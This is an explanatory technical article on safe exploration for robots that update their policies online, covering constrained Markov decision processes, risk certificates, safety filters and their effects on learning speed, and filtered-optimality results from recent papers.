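# Safe exploration when robots update their policies online: caution, speed of learning and certified risk

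## What does it mean for a robot to learn safely while it works?

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm. It matters a great deal for robots that keep learning after deployment, because their trials happen among real objects and people. Very tight limits may keep a robot from gathering the data it needs to improve, and a bold change in behaviour may make a safe robot dangerous. Researchers in control theory and machine learning have worked on both difficulties, but they do not always mean the same thing by "safe".

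In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) used a small remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions a second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it senses, and is usually a neural network. As the car drives, it receives a reward, a number that goes up as the car gets closer to the goal. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust the policy to increase the total reward over a trial.

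Suppose the car starts with a cautious policy that swings wide around the tyres. This route works but is slow. If the car only ever repeats it, the data cannot show whether the car could pass half a metre closer at a higher speed. To find out, the car has to explore, which means trying actions whose outcome is uncertain in order to learn from them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) pointed out that exploration is dangerous for the same reason it is useful, which is that the agent does not yet understand the consequences well. After one or more trials, the learning algorithm changes π to fit the new data. This change is called an online update if the robot gathered the data while operating. A working robot may go through many online updates, and each one produces a policy that has never driven the car before.

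### Why training in simulation leaves a gap

Developers often let the car crash in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, and this helps. But no simulator is perfect. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) stresses that the "reality gap" between simulated and real behaviour consists of many smaller gaps, each from some physical mechanism that is modelled slightly inaccurately in the simulator.

*Physical AI* (2026) sorts these gaps by cause. In a dynamics gap, the real car responds to a command differently from the simulated one, for example by overshooting a turn or slipping where the simulated tyres gripped. A distribution gap appears when the robot meets starting positions, objects or tasks that its training left out. In an objective gap, success in the simulator is not success in reality. For example, a simulator may count an insertion as successful because the robot pushed the part in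 to the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. Errors from any of these gaps grow in closed loop, where each action depends on where the last one left the robot. A car that slides ten centimetres wide must choose its next action from a position that its training may never have covered, so that action is likely to be worse.

Engineers can shrink the dynamics gap by measuring the real robot and correcting the simulator, or by training across many randomised versions of the simulator, but they cannot simulate conditions they have not foreseen. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, give this as the reason for learning in service. Their 16 two-armed robots worked on eight tasks, from restocking groceries to brewing tea, and fed their experience into one shared policy. The team kept updating this policy and sending it back to the robots, and the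 average success rate reached 95%. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports the same kind of shared learning with fleets of up to 96 robots. Sharing a policy gives it more data to learn from, but also allows one bad update to reach every robot in the fleet.

### The standard model: reward, cost and a budget

Most of the work on this problem starts from the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At each step t the robot is in a state s, takes an action a, and lands in a next state whose probability depends only on those two. It collects a reward r(s, a). The CMDP adds a second number, the cost c(s, a), which measures harm. For a trial of T steps, the task is to find

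$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

E is the average over everything random in a trial, such as the starting position and the noise in the motion, and d is the cost budget. For the car, r can measure progress towards the goal. For c, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the kinetic energy that a similar car lost in collisions.

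If a robot maximises its reward minus a penalty for harm, somebody has to choose the penalty's weight. If the weight is too small, the reward for a fast run can outweigh the penalty for a crash. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to squat. A plain penalty did about as well as their constrained method, but only at a suitable weight. The right weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

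Papers differ on whether the formula discounts later costs. Many versions do, multiplying the cost at step t by γ to the power t, with γ slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99 and 60 steps a second, a collision five seconds into the trial counts for about 5% as much as the same collision at the start. Discounting may be mathematically convenient, but it is an odd way to measure damage to a car, since the same collision does the same damage whenever it happens.

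### Three meanings of "safe"

The CMDP constraint limits an average. A stricter definition requires the probability of any violation during a trial to be at most some small ε. The strictest allows no violations. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety in much the same way, as soft, probabilistic and hard constraints. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations.

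Two imaginary cars show how much the definitions differ. The first scrapes a tyre lightly in every trial, at a cost of 1 each time. The second has a 1% chance in each trial of hitting a tyre at full speed, at a cost of 100, and otherwise drives cleanly. Both have an average cost of 1 per trial, so both satisfy a CMDP constraint with d = 1. Suppose, however, that a violation is any trial that costs more than 10. The first car never commits one, so it meets even the strictest definition. The second commits one with probability 0.01, so it fails for any ε below 0.01, and its chance of crashing at least once in 100 trials is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

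If any contact counts as a violation, the ranking reverses, because the first car violates the limit in every trial and the second in one trial out of 100. So besides choosing a definition, the designer has to decide what counts as harm.

There is a bridge from averages to probabilities, though it runs one way. Let every unsafe step cost 1. A trial with any violation then has at least one unsafe step, which gives the inequality in Wachi and colleagues' survey:

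$$\mathbb{P}(\text{any unsafe step in the trial})\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

A budget of d = ε on the count therefore guarantees a violation probability of at most ε. The drawback is conservatism, which means forbidding behaviour that would have been acceptable. Suppose a policy enters the unsafe zone in one trial out of 200 but stays there for 40 steps when it does. With ε = 0.01, its violation probability of 0.005 is acceptable, but its expected count of 0.2 exceeds the budget. Mestres and colleagues accepted a trade-off of this kind in their experiments, since training directly on the probability tended to stall, possibly because its signal is so sparse.

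To be certain of staying within a limit on total damage, a robot may need to keep track of the damage it has already done. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which each move to the left earns a reward and does one unit of damage, a move to the right ends the trial, and total damage must never exceed a fixed allowance. The best plan is to go left until the allowance runs out and then go right. A policy based only on the robot's present position doesn't track how many times it has gone left, so if it ever goes left, it might do so too often. The only such policy that is certain to comply goes right at once and earns the least. Castellano and colleagues solve this by also basing the policy on how much of the allowance remains.

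The right definition depends on the hazard. Hard limits suit cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a road collision, according to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025). However, they need accurate models and make the robot more cautious. Soft limits suit preferences and slips the robot can recover from, such as briefly going a little too fast.

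### Safe afterwards, or safe throughout

None of the three definitions specifies when the limit applies. Many algorithms for CMDPs guarantee that the budget holds only after learning has converged, and Castellano and colleagues note that the number of violations before then may be unbounded. This hardly matters in a simulator, but a real car could break many parts before its first acceptable run. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Improves the Robot?* that a policy that is safe after training may still cause harm while it collects experience.

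A robot that learns at work needs the stronger property. If π₀ is its starting policy and π₁ to π_K are the results of K successive updates, the requirement is

$$J_c(\pi_k)\le d\quad\text{for every } k=0,1,\dots,K .$$

No such condition applies to reward, because a slow run during learning does no harm. The requirement on cost is hard to meet because a person or an algorithm must judge π_k before it has ever run, using data that other policies produced.

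### What a certificate covers, and how sure it is

A certificate is a proof or statistical bound that risk stays below a stated level under stated assumptions. It may cover a single action, for example by showing that a car that steers left from its current state can still avoid the tyres. Safety filters work on single actions too, checking each proposed action and replacing it if it could lead to failure. A certificate for a whole trial bounds the chance of any violation between start and finish. A certificate for a policy bounds the average risk over all the trials the policy will face under the stated conditions, so it may allow an occasional bad trial. It lapses at the next online update because the update produces a different policy.

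Brunke and colleagues' probabilistic level limits the chance of a violation at each step, so the risk over a whole trial can be much higher. A ten-second trial at 60 decisions a second has 600 steps. If each step carried an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, about 45% of trials would contain at least one. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% per trial by adding up the risks of the steps would require a risk of roughly one in 60,000 per step.

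These statements use two small probabilities. The risk level ε is the largest accepted probability of a violation. The other, δ, is the probability that the certificate is wrong, perhaps because the test trials went unusually well by chance, and 1 − δ is the confidence. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the claim is that at most one trial in 100 contains a violation, and the procedure used to make the claim gives a false result at most one time in 20. If the claim is false, δ does not limit the true violation rate, which could be 2% or 40%.

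Papers use these letters differently (Mestres and colleagues write δ for the risk level), and some guarantees contain only one of the two. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy their algorithm runs keeps its expected cost within d. Their guarantee has no ε because d limits an average.

Much of the difficulty in obtaining a certificate comes from epistemic uncertainty, which is due to lack of data. Uncertainty about how well the tyres grip this particular floor is an example. It shrinks as data arrive, but random jitter between runs remains however long the car drives. Wendl and colleagues represent epistemic uncertainty as a set of plausible models of the car, all consistent with the data so far. Vignola and colleagues draw a finite sample of models and accept a policy only if its expected cost stays within a slightly tightened budget under every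 one of them. Further driving narrows the range of plausible models, so more policies pass this test.

### Why the robot must know something beforehand

Before the first trial the robot has no data of its own, and caution alone cannot make up for that. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, one with unlimited reward and the other with unlimited loss, and can only guess which is which. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call the situation "hopeless" for an agent that can learn only by trying actions.

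Letting the robot do nothing does not make safe learning possible in general. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the robot meets a new situation in each round and either runs its existing policy or abstains for a reward of 0. Running the policy can earn at most 1, but the reward may fall by up to L for each unit of distance from familiar situations. Suppose there are N rounds, all at distance N from anything familiar, and the world is either good, so the policy earns 1 every time, or bad, so it earns 1 − LN. The robot cannot tell which world it is in before it acts. If it always abstains and the world is good, it gives up N in total. If it acts even once and the world is bad, it loses at least LN − 1. Both losses grow at least linearly with N, so no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal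 Agent* (2020) concludes that familiar goals for learning agents are unsuitable where destruction always remains possible.

Safety guarantees therefore rest on assumptions, and the assumptions usually take one of these forms:

- **A model with bounded error.** Vignola and colleagues assume a starting model of the car and a known limit on how wrong it can be. They also assume that at least one policy stays within the budget, with a margin, under every model inside that limit.
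- **A safe baseline policy.** This is a policy already known to be acceptably safe, such as the wide route around the tyres. Abstaining is the simplest case, and it is not always available: a car can usually stop, while a drone in flight cannot just switch off. Many methods also need to know how much slack the baseline has below the limit.
- **Labels for forbidden actions.** An engineer may write the limits down in advance, or a human supervisor may show the right action when the robot asks. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner that asks ever more rarely is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. If the supervisor's way of acting is simple enough to learn, and advice for one situation carries over to similar ones, then both the rate of questions and the added risk can fall to zero.

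These forms often occur together. Wendl and colleagues assume a cautious policy that meets the budget under every model in their initial plausible set. When that set comes from a simulator, they also assume a limit on how much the simulator differs from reality. Whether a particular car on a particular floor stays within that limit is an empirical question that the car's own data cannot answer before the first drive.

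## How do strict safety limits slow or stop learning?

Any strict safety limit rules out some trials, and the robot loses the data they would have provided. Limits can also degrade the data the robot does collect, or disrupt how the learning algorithm uses it. Much of this indirect harm depends on how engineers enforce a limit, so they can often reduce it without loosening the limit.

### Overridden actions teach the robot little

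A safety filter might cap a delivery robot's speed at 0.2 m/s near people. The robot then drives at 0.2 m/s whether its policy proposes 0.21, 0.5 or 2 m/s. All three proposals take it to the same place and earn the same reward, so the robot cannot learn from its data whether one is better than another.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network alongside the policy, called a critic, to estimate the future reward that follows an action in a given state. The algorithm works out which small change to the action would raise the critic's estimate, and adjusts the policy in that direction. Here, an accurate critic gives the same estimate for every speed above 0.2 m/s. If the best speed is actually 0.15 m/s, the algorithm won't adjust a policy that proposes 0.5 m/s towards it.

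Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this effect "action aliasing" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They prove that it arises whenever a filter replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one and the safe actions form a convex set, meaning one without dents or holes. If an action has several dimensions, only part of the learning signal disappears. The robot can still learn which way to move along the boundary of the safe actions, but not whether to move back across it.

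In a small demonstration, a policy was updated for 50 steps to maximize a trained critic's value estimates for one fixed state of a simulated quadrotor. Without a safety filter, the policy found the best action, which was safe. With the filter, the policy never proposed an action inside the safe set, and the filter's corrections did not produce the best action. A poor critic can do better here than a perfect one, because its errors may leave a slight slope where the true values are flat.

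When the safety filter overrides an action, the algorithm can record the outcome against either the proposed action (0.5 m/s) or the executed one (0.2 m/s). Recording the proposed action treats the filter as part of the environment. Recording the executed action lets the critic learn the physics more accurately, but gives it no data about speeds above the limit. On-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's choices, have to record the proposed action, as Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) explain in *Safety Filtering While Training*. Off-policy algorithms can learn from other policies' data, so they can record either action.

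Another option is to build the filter into the policy, so that the algorithm can calculate how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. But when the proposal is well above 0.2 m/s, changing it slightly does not change the executed action. This design therefore moves the flat spot from the critic to the filter, where errors in the critic can no longer soften it. Markgraf and colleagues compared the two designs on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs each. With an algorithm whose policy picks a single action for each state, the built-in filter was slightly better on a pendulum but clearly worse on the other three tasks, and several of its runs never converged.

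The usual remedy is to charge the policy for each override:

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)-w\,\lVert a-a_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2 .$$

The penalty is w(a − a_safe)², where a is the proposed action, a_safe is the executed one and w is a weight. With w = 1 and a limit of 0.2 m/s, the penalty is 0.09 for a proposal of 0.5 m/s and 0.01 for one of 0.3 m/s, so the learning signal again favours proposals closer to the limit. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) tested several kinds of filter with five learning algorithms on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, and found that a penalty for triggering the filter improved training.

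The penalty does not always help. In Markgraf and colleagues' tests, a large weight made results on the pendulum much worse for some algorithms. On a navigation task, where the shortest route runs close to the obstacles, penalties slightly hurt an algorithm that was already doing well. The designer therefore still has to choose a weight, as with a plain penalty for harm, but a bad choice now reduces reward and not safety, because the filter still blocks unsafe actions.

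### Chattering at the boundary

A policy that does not account for its safety filter may keep proposing unsafe actions. The filter pushes the robot away from the limit, the policy drives it toward the limit again, and the robot jerks back and forth, which control engineers call chattering. Chattering wears the machine and fills the data with nearly identical experiences.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues provoked chattering in a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, by having it follow a figure-eight path that ran slightly outside the permitted area. They measured chattering by how sharply the commands changed from one step to the next. Policies trained without the safety filter and then flown with it averaged 16.4. Training with the filter and a penalty for its corrections reduced this to 7.5 at a penalty weight of 1 and 3.8 at a weight of 10. Reward also rose from about 200 to 214 and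 211, respectively, out of a possible 250. When they flew policies from a similar procedure on a real Crazyflie, chattering fell by up to 35%.

These experiments also show that a filter can speed up learning. The fastest policy trained with a filter reached 80% of its final reward in one-seventh as many training steps as the fastest one trained without. The filter keeps the drone from spending its trials in crashes and other hopeless states. The drone broke a limit in 67% to 83% of training steps without a filter, compared with about 0.2% with one. Those remaining violations occurred only because the team had softened the limits slightly so that the filter could always find a solution. However, the filter added computing time, making each training step take about five times as long.

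The policies could also come to depend on the filter. When the team switched it off, the average reward of policies trained at a weight of 1 fell from 214 to 31. At a weight of 10, the average held at 211, but the policies still broke the limits.

In the worst case, a safety filter stops the robot completely. Suppose a tyre stands between a car and its goal. The policy proposes driving forward, the filter substitutes the nearest safe action, which is to stand still, and the same thing happens at the next step. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* lists such deadlocks as an open problem for filters based on barrier functions, which restrict how fast a robot may approach the edge of its safe set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filter need not lower the performance a policy reaches in the long run,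 but a robot that learns on the job also has to function while it is still learning.

### Caution can keep itself in place

Flat signals arise even when the dangerous states are known exactly. Usually they aren't, and a careful method then forbids whatever it cannot show to be safe. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), for example, counts a state as safe only if an upper bound on its risk is below a threshold. A state with a low estimated risk can fail this test because the estimate is uncertain. The robot then avoids the state and collects no data there, so the uncertainty remains and the state can stay forbidden indefinitely, even if it is harmless.

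More data from one state does not necessarily show whether another is safe. Suppose the race car may accept a 3% risk of touching a tyre as it passes, and its data show that the risk is at most 1% at a gap of one metre. If nothing links the risk at one gap to the risk at another, a thousand more laps at one metre will not help the car estimate the risk at half a metre. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* assumes a limit on how fast risk changes from one state to the next. If that limit is 5 percentage points per metre, the car can go 0.4 m closer, to a gap of 0.6 m, before the upper bound on its risk reaches 3%.

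How much further the car can move in depends on where it drives. If it stays at one metre, more laps might lower the bound there from 1% to 0.8%, which would certify another 4 cm, but progress stops once the bound is close to the true risk. If the car drives at 0.6 m instead and finds that the risk there is at most 1.5%, it can move in by another 0.3 m. So the robot has to go to the edge of what it knows to be safe, even when that earns no extra reward. The algorithm in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) first considers the certified states from which the safe region could grow, and sends the agent to the one whose safety it knows least about. SafeOpt, an earlier method for tuning controllers, uses a similar idea.

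The problem is especially difficult for robots that start from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded data. These methods avoid untested actions by penalising uncertain ones or keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour. In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue that this caution "severely paralyzes" exploration when engineers later deploy the robot to gather new data, so it mostly revisits what the old data already covered.

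They tried to fix this with a reward for approaching a chosen, moderate level of uncertainty. If the robot gains points for each increase in uncertainty and loses them for each decrease, its total depends only on where it starts and finishes. Moving along the frontier, where uncertainty is constant, adds no points, so this reward alone gives the robot no reason to keep moving once it gets there. They therefore added a second reward for moving along the frontier. In a simulated navigation task, the robot went to the edge of the uncertain region, travelled along it and then headed for its goal. The team wrote the map of uncertainty by hand, which made the test easier. A real robot would have to estimate that map, and underestimating the uncertainty could lead it into danger.

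Wendl and colleagues handle the problem by making the real car cautious and the planning in a learned model optimistic. For the real car, their estimate of future cost includes a penalty at each step in proportion to the model's uncertainty, and the car switches to its cautious policy before the estimate can exceed the budget. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of only 0.01 per step adds up to 1 over a long trial, which would use up a budget of d = 1. Inside the learned model, where collisions do no damage, the planner gets a bonus for reaching uncertain states, which steers the car towards places where new data would shrink the penalty.

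### Inflated risk estimates can hide the safer action

Many robots have no explicit safe set and rely instead on a safety critic, a network that estimates the future harm from an action much as an ordinary critic estimates future reward. An estimate that is too low can cause a crash, so *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) proposed deliberately overestimating the harm. Its training procedure raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data.

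To see the drawback, write Q_r(s, a) for the estimated future reward and Q_c(s, a) for the estimated future cost. A common way to enforce a budget is to move the policy in the direction

$$\nabla_a Q_r(s,a)-\lambda\,\nabla_a Q_c(s,a),$$

where ∇_a is the slope with respect to the action and λ is a weight that rises while the average cost exceeds the budget. Adding the same constant to every cost estimate would leave the slopes unchanged. But if the critic raises a merely unfamiliar action to the same level as a dangerous one, the slope between them disappears. A larger λ cannot restore it, since it only multiplies zero. Where the inflated estimates slope the wrong way, a larger λ makes matters worse.

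Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, designed the Uncertain Safety Critic to inflate costs only where there is reason to. For each recorded sample in a training batch, they calculate an uncertainty score

$$u=g^{\top}\Big(\sum_i g_i g_i^{\top}+\kappa I\Big)^{-1}g .$$

Here g is the gradient of the sample's predicted cost with respect to the critic's parameters, the g_i are the gradients for all samples in the batch, and κ is a small constant that keeps the inverse well defined. If 100 samples in the batch have the same g, each has a score u of about 0.01, while a sample unlike any other scores close to 1. The pressure to overestimate is proportional to log(1 + u), so it is about 70 times as strong for the unusual sample. This pressure doubles if the sample's predicted cost is above the batch average.

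This makes the critic careful about unfamiliar actions without making them more familiar. Bethell and colleagues note that sparsely covered regions could remain over-penalised for good, so the caution would sustain itself. After each update, their method therefore nudges the predicted costs of the most uncertain samples towards a weighted average of the costs of nearby, better-known samples. This average is an educated guess and would be too low if a narrow hazard lay between two familiar safe places, so the procedure discourages large changes in the predictions.

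They tested the design on six simulated tasks, with five runs per method. The table covers two of them, both with a cost budget of 5. In CarGoal2 a car has to reach a goal among 20 hazards, and in CarButton2 it has to press the right button among 14 hazards. Gradient error measures how far the slopes of the cost estimates are from the true slopes. Rewards and costs are averages per trial, and the success rates come from ten later runs of the trained policies.

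| Method | CarGoal2: gradient error | CarGoal2: reward / cost | CarButton2: reward / cost | CarButton2: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | – | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 100% |
| Standard safety critic | 0.58 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 0% |
| Conservative safety critic | 1.95 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 80% |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 0.10 | 8.84 / 5.05 | 7.69 / 6.32 | 100% |

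The paper's headline results are that its new critic cut gradient error by about 83% compared with the standard critic (0.10 against 0.58), and safety violations by about 40% compared with a learner that has no safety method. The 40% figure is the fall in cost on the button tasks. Compared with the conservative critic, the new critic mainly gained reward. Its costs were about the same on CarButton2 and slightly higher on the easier button task. Its average cost was over budget in four of the six tasks, though only slightly in CarGoal2.

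The results support the mechanism only in part. The new critic had the most accurate slopes and the highest reward on both tasks. But on CarGoal2 the conservative critic had much worse slopes than the standard one and still did better on reward and cost, so inaccurate slopes cannot be the whole explanation. On CarButton2, the standard critic's policy incurred no cost in the ten later runs but never pressed the right button, which shows that learning can fail while safety looks excellent.

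### A safety layer can slow harmless actions

Some methods avoid overrides by changing how the policy's actions map to motions. In one such method, ATACOM ("Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold"), the policy can output any action, and a layer of matrix arithmetic turns it into a motion that stays within the limits.

Suppose a limit has the form k(s) ≤ 0, where −k(s) is the distance left before a robot arm hits the table. ATACOM adds a slack variable μ ≥ 0 that stands for this remaining distance, so that

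$$k(s)+\mu=0 .$$

The pairs (s, μ) that satisfy this equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. A motion tangent to the surface keeps the equation true, so as the arm approaches the table, μ shrinks by the same amount. The layer makes μ change more slowly as it nears zero, through the factor α(μ) = exp(βμ) − 1, where the designer sets β. The command sent to the robot has three parts. The first cancels drift towards the limit, such as the effect of momentum, the second pulls the robot back if it has strayed off the surface, and the third is the policy's action converted into a tangent motion.

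For an arm that moves straight towards or away from the table at a commanded speed, the conversion comes down to multiplying the speed by

$$\frac{\alpha(\mu)}{\sqrt{1+\alpha(\mu)^2}} .$$

With β = 4 per metre, the arm keeps nearly all its speed at 1 m from the table, 44% at 10 cm and 4% at 1 cm. It slows to a halt before contact, and the policy gets a graded response instead of an abrupt override. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) shows that violations stay bounded under disturbances and reports a test on a real air-hockey robot.

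The same factor also slows the robot when it moves away from a limit. An arm 1 cm from the table can move away at only 4% of its speed, so once exploration has brought the robot close to a limit, it is slow to leave. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes this in a version called ATACOM-DC. After cancelling the drift, the layer checks whether the action would bring the robot closer to each limit. It slows the action only for the limits the robot is approaching, so the arm can leave the table at full speed. If the model of the robot and its limits is perfect, the safety guarantee is the same as before, because the layer only stops interfering with actions that lead away from danger.

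All the tests were in simulation, and the main comparisons used 15 runs with different random seeds. A seven-jointed KUKA arm had to shoot a puck into a goal, a three-jointed arm had to do the same in two dimensions, and a quadrotor had to follow a moving target around a large cylinder. The directional version learned faster in all three tasks and generally performed better by the end. The gain was clearest for the KUKA arm, which scored more often and hit the puck harder.

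Both versions had very few violations. Over all of training, ATACOM-DC had about as many as the original or fewer, but it had more in the first epochs, when its looser layer let an untrained policy move more. For a robot that learns on real hardware from the start, those early violations could matter more than the later reduction. The faster KUKA arm also broke limits slightly because the layer's model left out the motor torques and the low-level controller.

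Magliano and colleagues also trained without any constraints, which gives some idea of how the safety layer affects performance. On the quadrotor task and one version of the planar task, the unconstrained policies performed better by breaking the limits. On the KUKA task, the unconstrained algorithm failed to learn at all, so the layer made learning possible there. The benefit of directional limits was less certain when the robot had to learn the constraints from data. They sped up learning when the planar arm's actions set its velocity, but had no clear effect when its actions set its acceleration.

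Lowering the setting β widens the safety margin. With β = 1 instead of 4, the arm in the example above would keep only about 10% of its speed at a distance of 10 cm. In the original ATACOM, a wide margin therefore creates a large zone in which the robot moves equally slowly toward the limit and away from it. Magliano and colleagues tried several values of β on the planar and quadrotor tasks, with five runs for each. ATACOM-DC kept its performance even with wide margins and offered a better trade-off between performance and violations than the original.

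## Does safety have to cost performance in the end?

A safety layer can affect both how well a robot's policy eventually performs and how many trials the robot needs to get there. Final performance should be compared with that of the best policy that respects the safety limits, since a policy that breaks them may well perform better. There is a proof that a safety filter need not lower final performance by that standard, but it assumes a filter that few robots could have. Other results show that requiring zero violations can multiply the data a robot needs by a hundred or more.

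### A filter that keeps the best safe policy within reach

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* starts from a set of failure states that the robot must never enter, such as a car touching a wall. From some other states, failure is already unavoidable, as when a car is half a metre from the wall at full speed. The maximal safe set, Ω*, is the largest set of states from which the robot can avoid failure for ever, whatever random disturbances occur, so it excludes both kinds of state. In a state in Ω*, an action is safe if every next state it could lead to is also in Ω*.

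When the policy proposes action a in state s, a perfect filter φ executes a safe action φ(s, a), which is a itself if a is already safe. A filter that always stops a car might be safe, but it isn't perfect because it also overrides safe proposals. In the filtered decision process, the policy can still propose any action a, but the next state and the reward depend on φ(s, a).

The first of the theorem's three claims is that training is safe, however bad the policy is. If the robot starts in Ω*, the executed action keeps it there at the next step and, by the same argument, at every later step.

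The second claim is that learning still converges. Because φ is a fixed rule, the filtered process is an ordinary Markov decision process with its own rewards and transition probabilities. An algorithm that provably converges on all such processes therefore converges on this one, provided its usual conditions hold, such as trying every action often enough. Basic Q-learning, which stores a value for each state and action in a table, has such a proof, but methods that use large neural networks generally do not. With those methods, flat learning signals can still leave a policy short of the optimum without contradicting the theorem.

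The third claim is that the filter does not lower the best achievable reward. Let V(s) be the highest expected discounted reward from state s in the filtered process, and let A_safe(s) be the set of safe actions there. Then

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\big\{r(s,\varphi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\}=\max_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\}.$$

The two maxima are equal because φ turns every proposal into a safe action, and the policy can get any safe action by proposing it. The right-hand side gives the equation for the best policy that takes only safe actions. With γ below 1, this equation has exactly one bounded solution, so the two optimal values are the same. A policy whose value is within a small amount η of the optimum in the filtered process is therefore within η of the best safe policy's value, as long as the filter stays on after training.

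This last argument fails if the filter is too strict, because the filter then blocks some safe actions. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a room with a hole in the floor. The best route takes 8 steps and passes 20 cm from the hole, and the robot never drifts more than 5 cm off course. A filter with a 30 cm margin blocks this route and forces a 12-step detour, so the robot takes 4 extra steps per trip however long it trains. A perfect filter would allow the 8-step route. If the robot could drift by 25 cm, even a perfect filter would block that route, and the detour would be due to the safety requirement itself.

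The perfect filter could still be worse at first, since it leaves the robot more routes to try. Say the robot takes 14 steps per trip while it is learning, and needs 50 trips to settle on the short route under the perfect filter but only 20 to settle on the detour under the strict one. After 65 trips, the robot has wasted 300 steps under either filter. The strict filter is ahead until then, but falls further behind with every later trip.

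### What the experiments showed

The team tested the idea on a small car with two driven wheels in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed target while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a wall.

Neither of the two filters was perfect in the theorem's sense. Both used a fallback policy trained to avoid failure. The value-based filter relied on a network's estimate of whether the car was still safe. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car came safely to a stop. This check is reliable because a stopped car stays safe in these tasks, but it blocks safe actions from which this particular fallback policy would fail to stop in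 time.

The team trained the filtered policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm. One baseline was SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the trial. The other was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which tries to keep the expected cost below a set limit. Each method had five training runs.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in any run. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either baseline. On the Goal task, both filtered policies ended up performing about as well as plain SAC. CPO was far behind after the 100,000 steps each method was given, but it caught up with more training. On the Circle task, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and finished with the highest return. The team suggests that trying to go fast on this task sends an unfiltered car into the wall, so the filter prevents many wasted trials. On the Goal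 task, a direct path often misses the obstacles even without a filter.

In these results, filtering did no harm compared with two common algorithms, but nobody computed the best safe policy, so any loss relative to it is unknown. The count of zero violations covers only the training of the task policy. The safety policy behind the filters trained for 2 million simulator steps, 13 to 20 times the allowance for the task policies. Developers can reuse a filter for other tasks in the same world, so they need not repeat this training for each task, but a robot could hardly collect that much experience on real hardware before it had a filter.

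### What the theorem takes for granted

Building the perfect filter requires knowing Ω* before the first trial. Exact methods for computing Ω* become impractical beyond about six continuous state dimensions, while the car's observations had 40 or more. Disturbances also have to be bounded. If the model allows even a one-in-a-billion chance of a gust that could blow the robot into the hole from anywhere in the room, no state is safe, so Ω* is empty.

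The theorem also assumes that the world does not change. If the tyres wear and braking distances grow, some safe states become unsafe, and the old filter will still let the robot enter them. If a new floor gives better grip, the old filter becomes too strict. The filter must also stay fixed, so the theorem does not cover a robot that relaxes its filter as it learns. The paper leaves the speed of convergence to future work.

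A robot without a perfect filter cannot always learn one from experience. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) studies a learner that must satisfy an unknown limit in every round. The learner starts with some actions it knows are safe, and after each action it gets a noisy measurement of how close it came to the limit. If even perfect measurements of all its known safe actions could not show that any other action is safe, it can never try anything new. If its best known safe action is then worse than the best safe action by an amount c*, it loses at least c* in every round forever.

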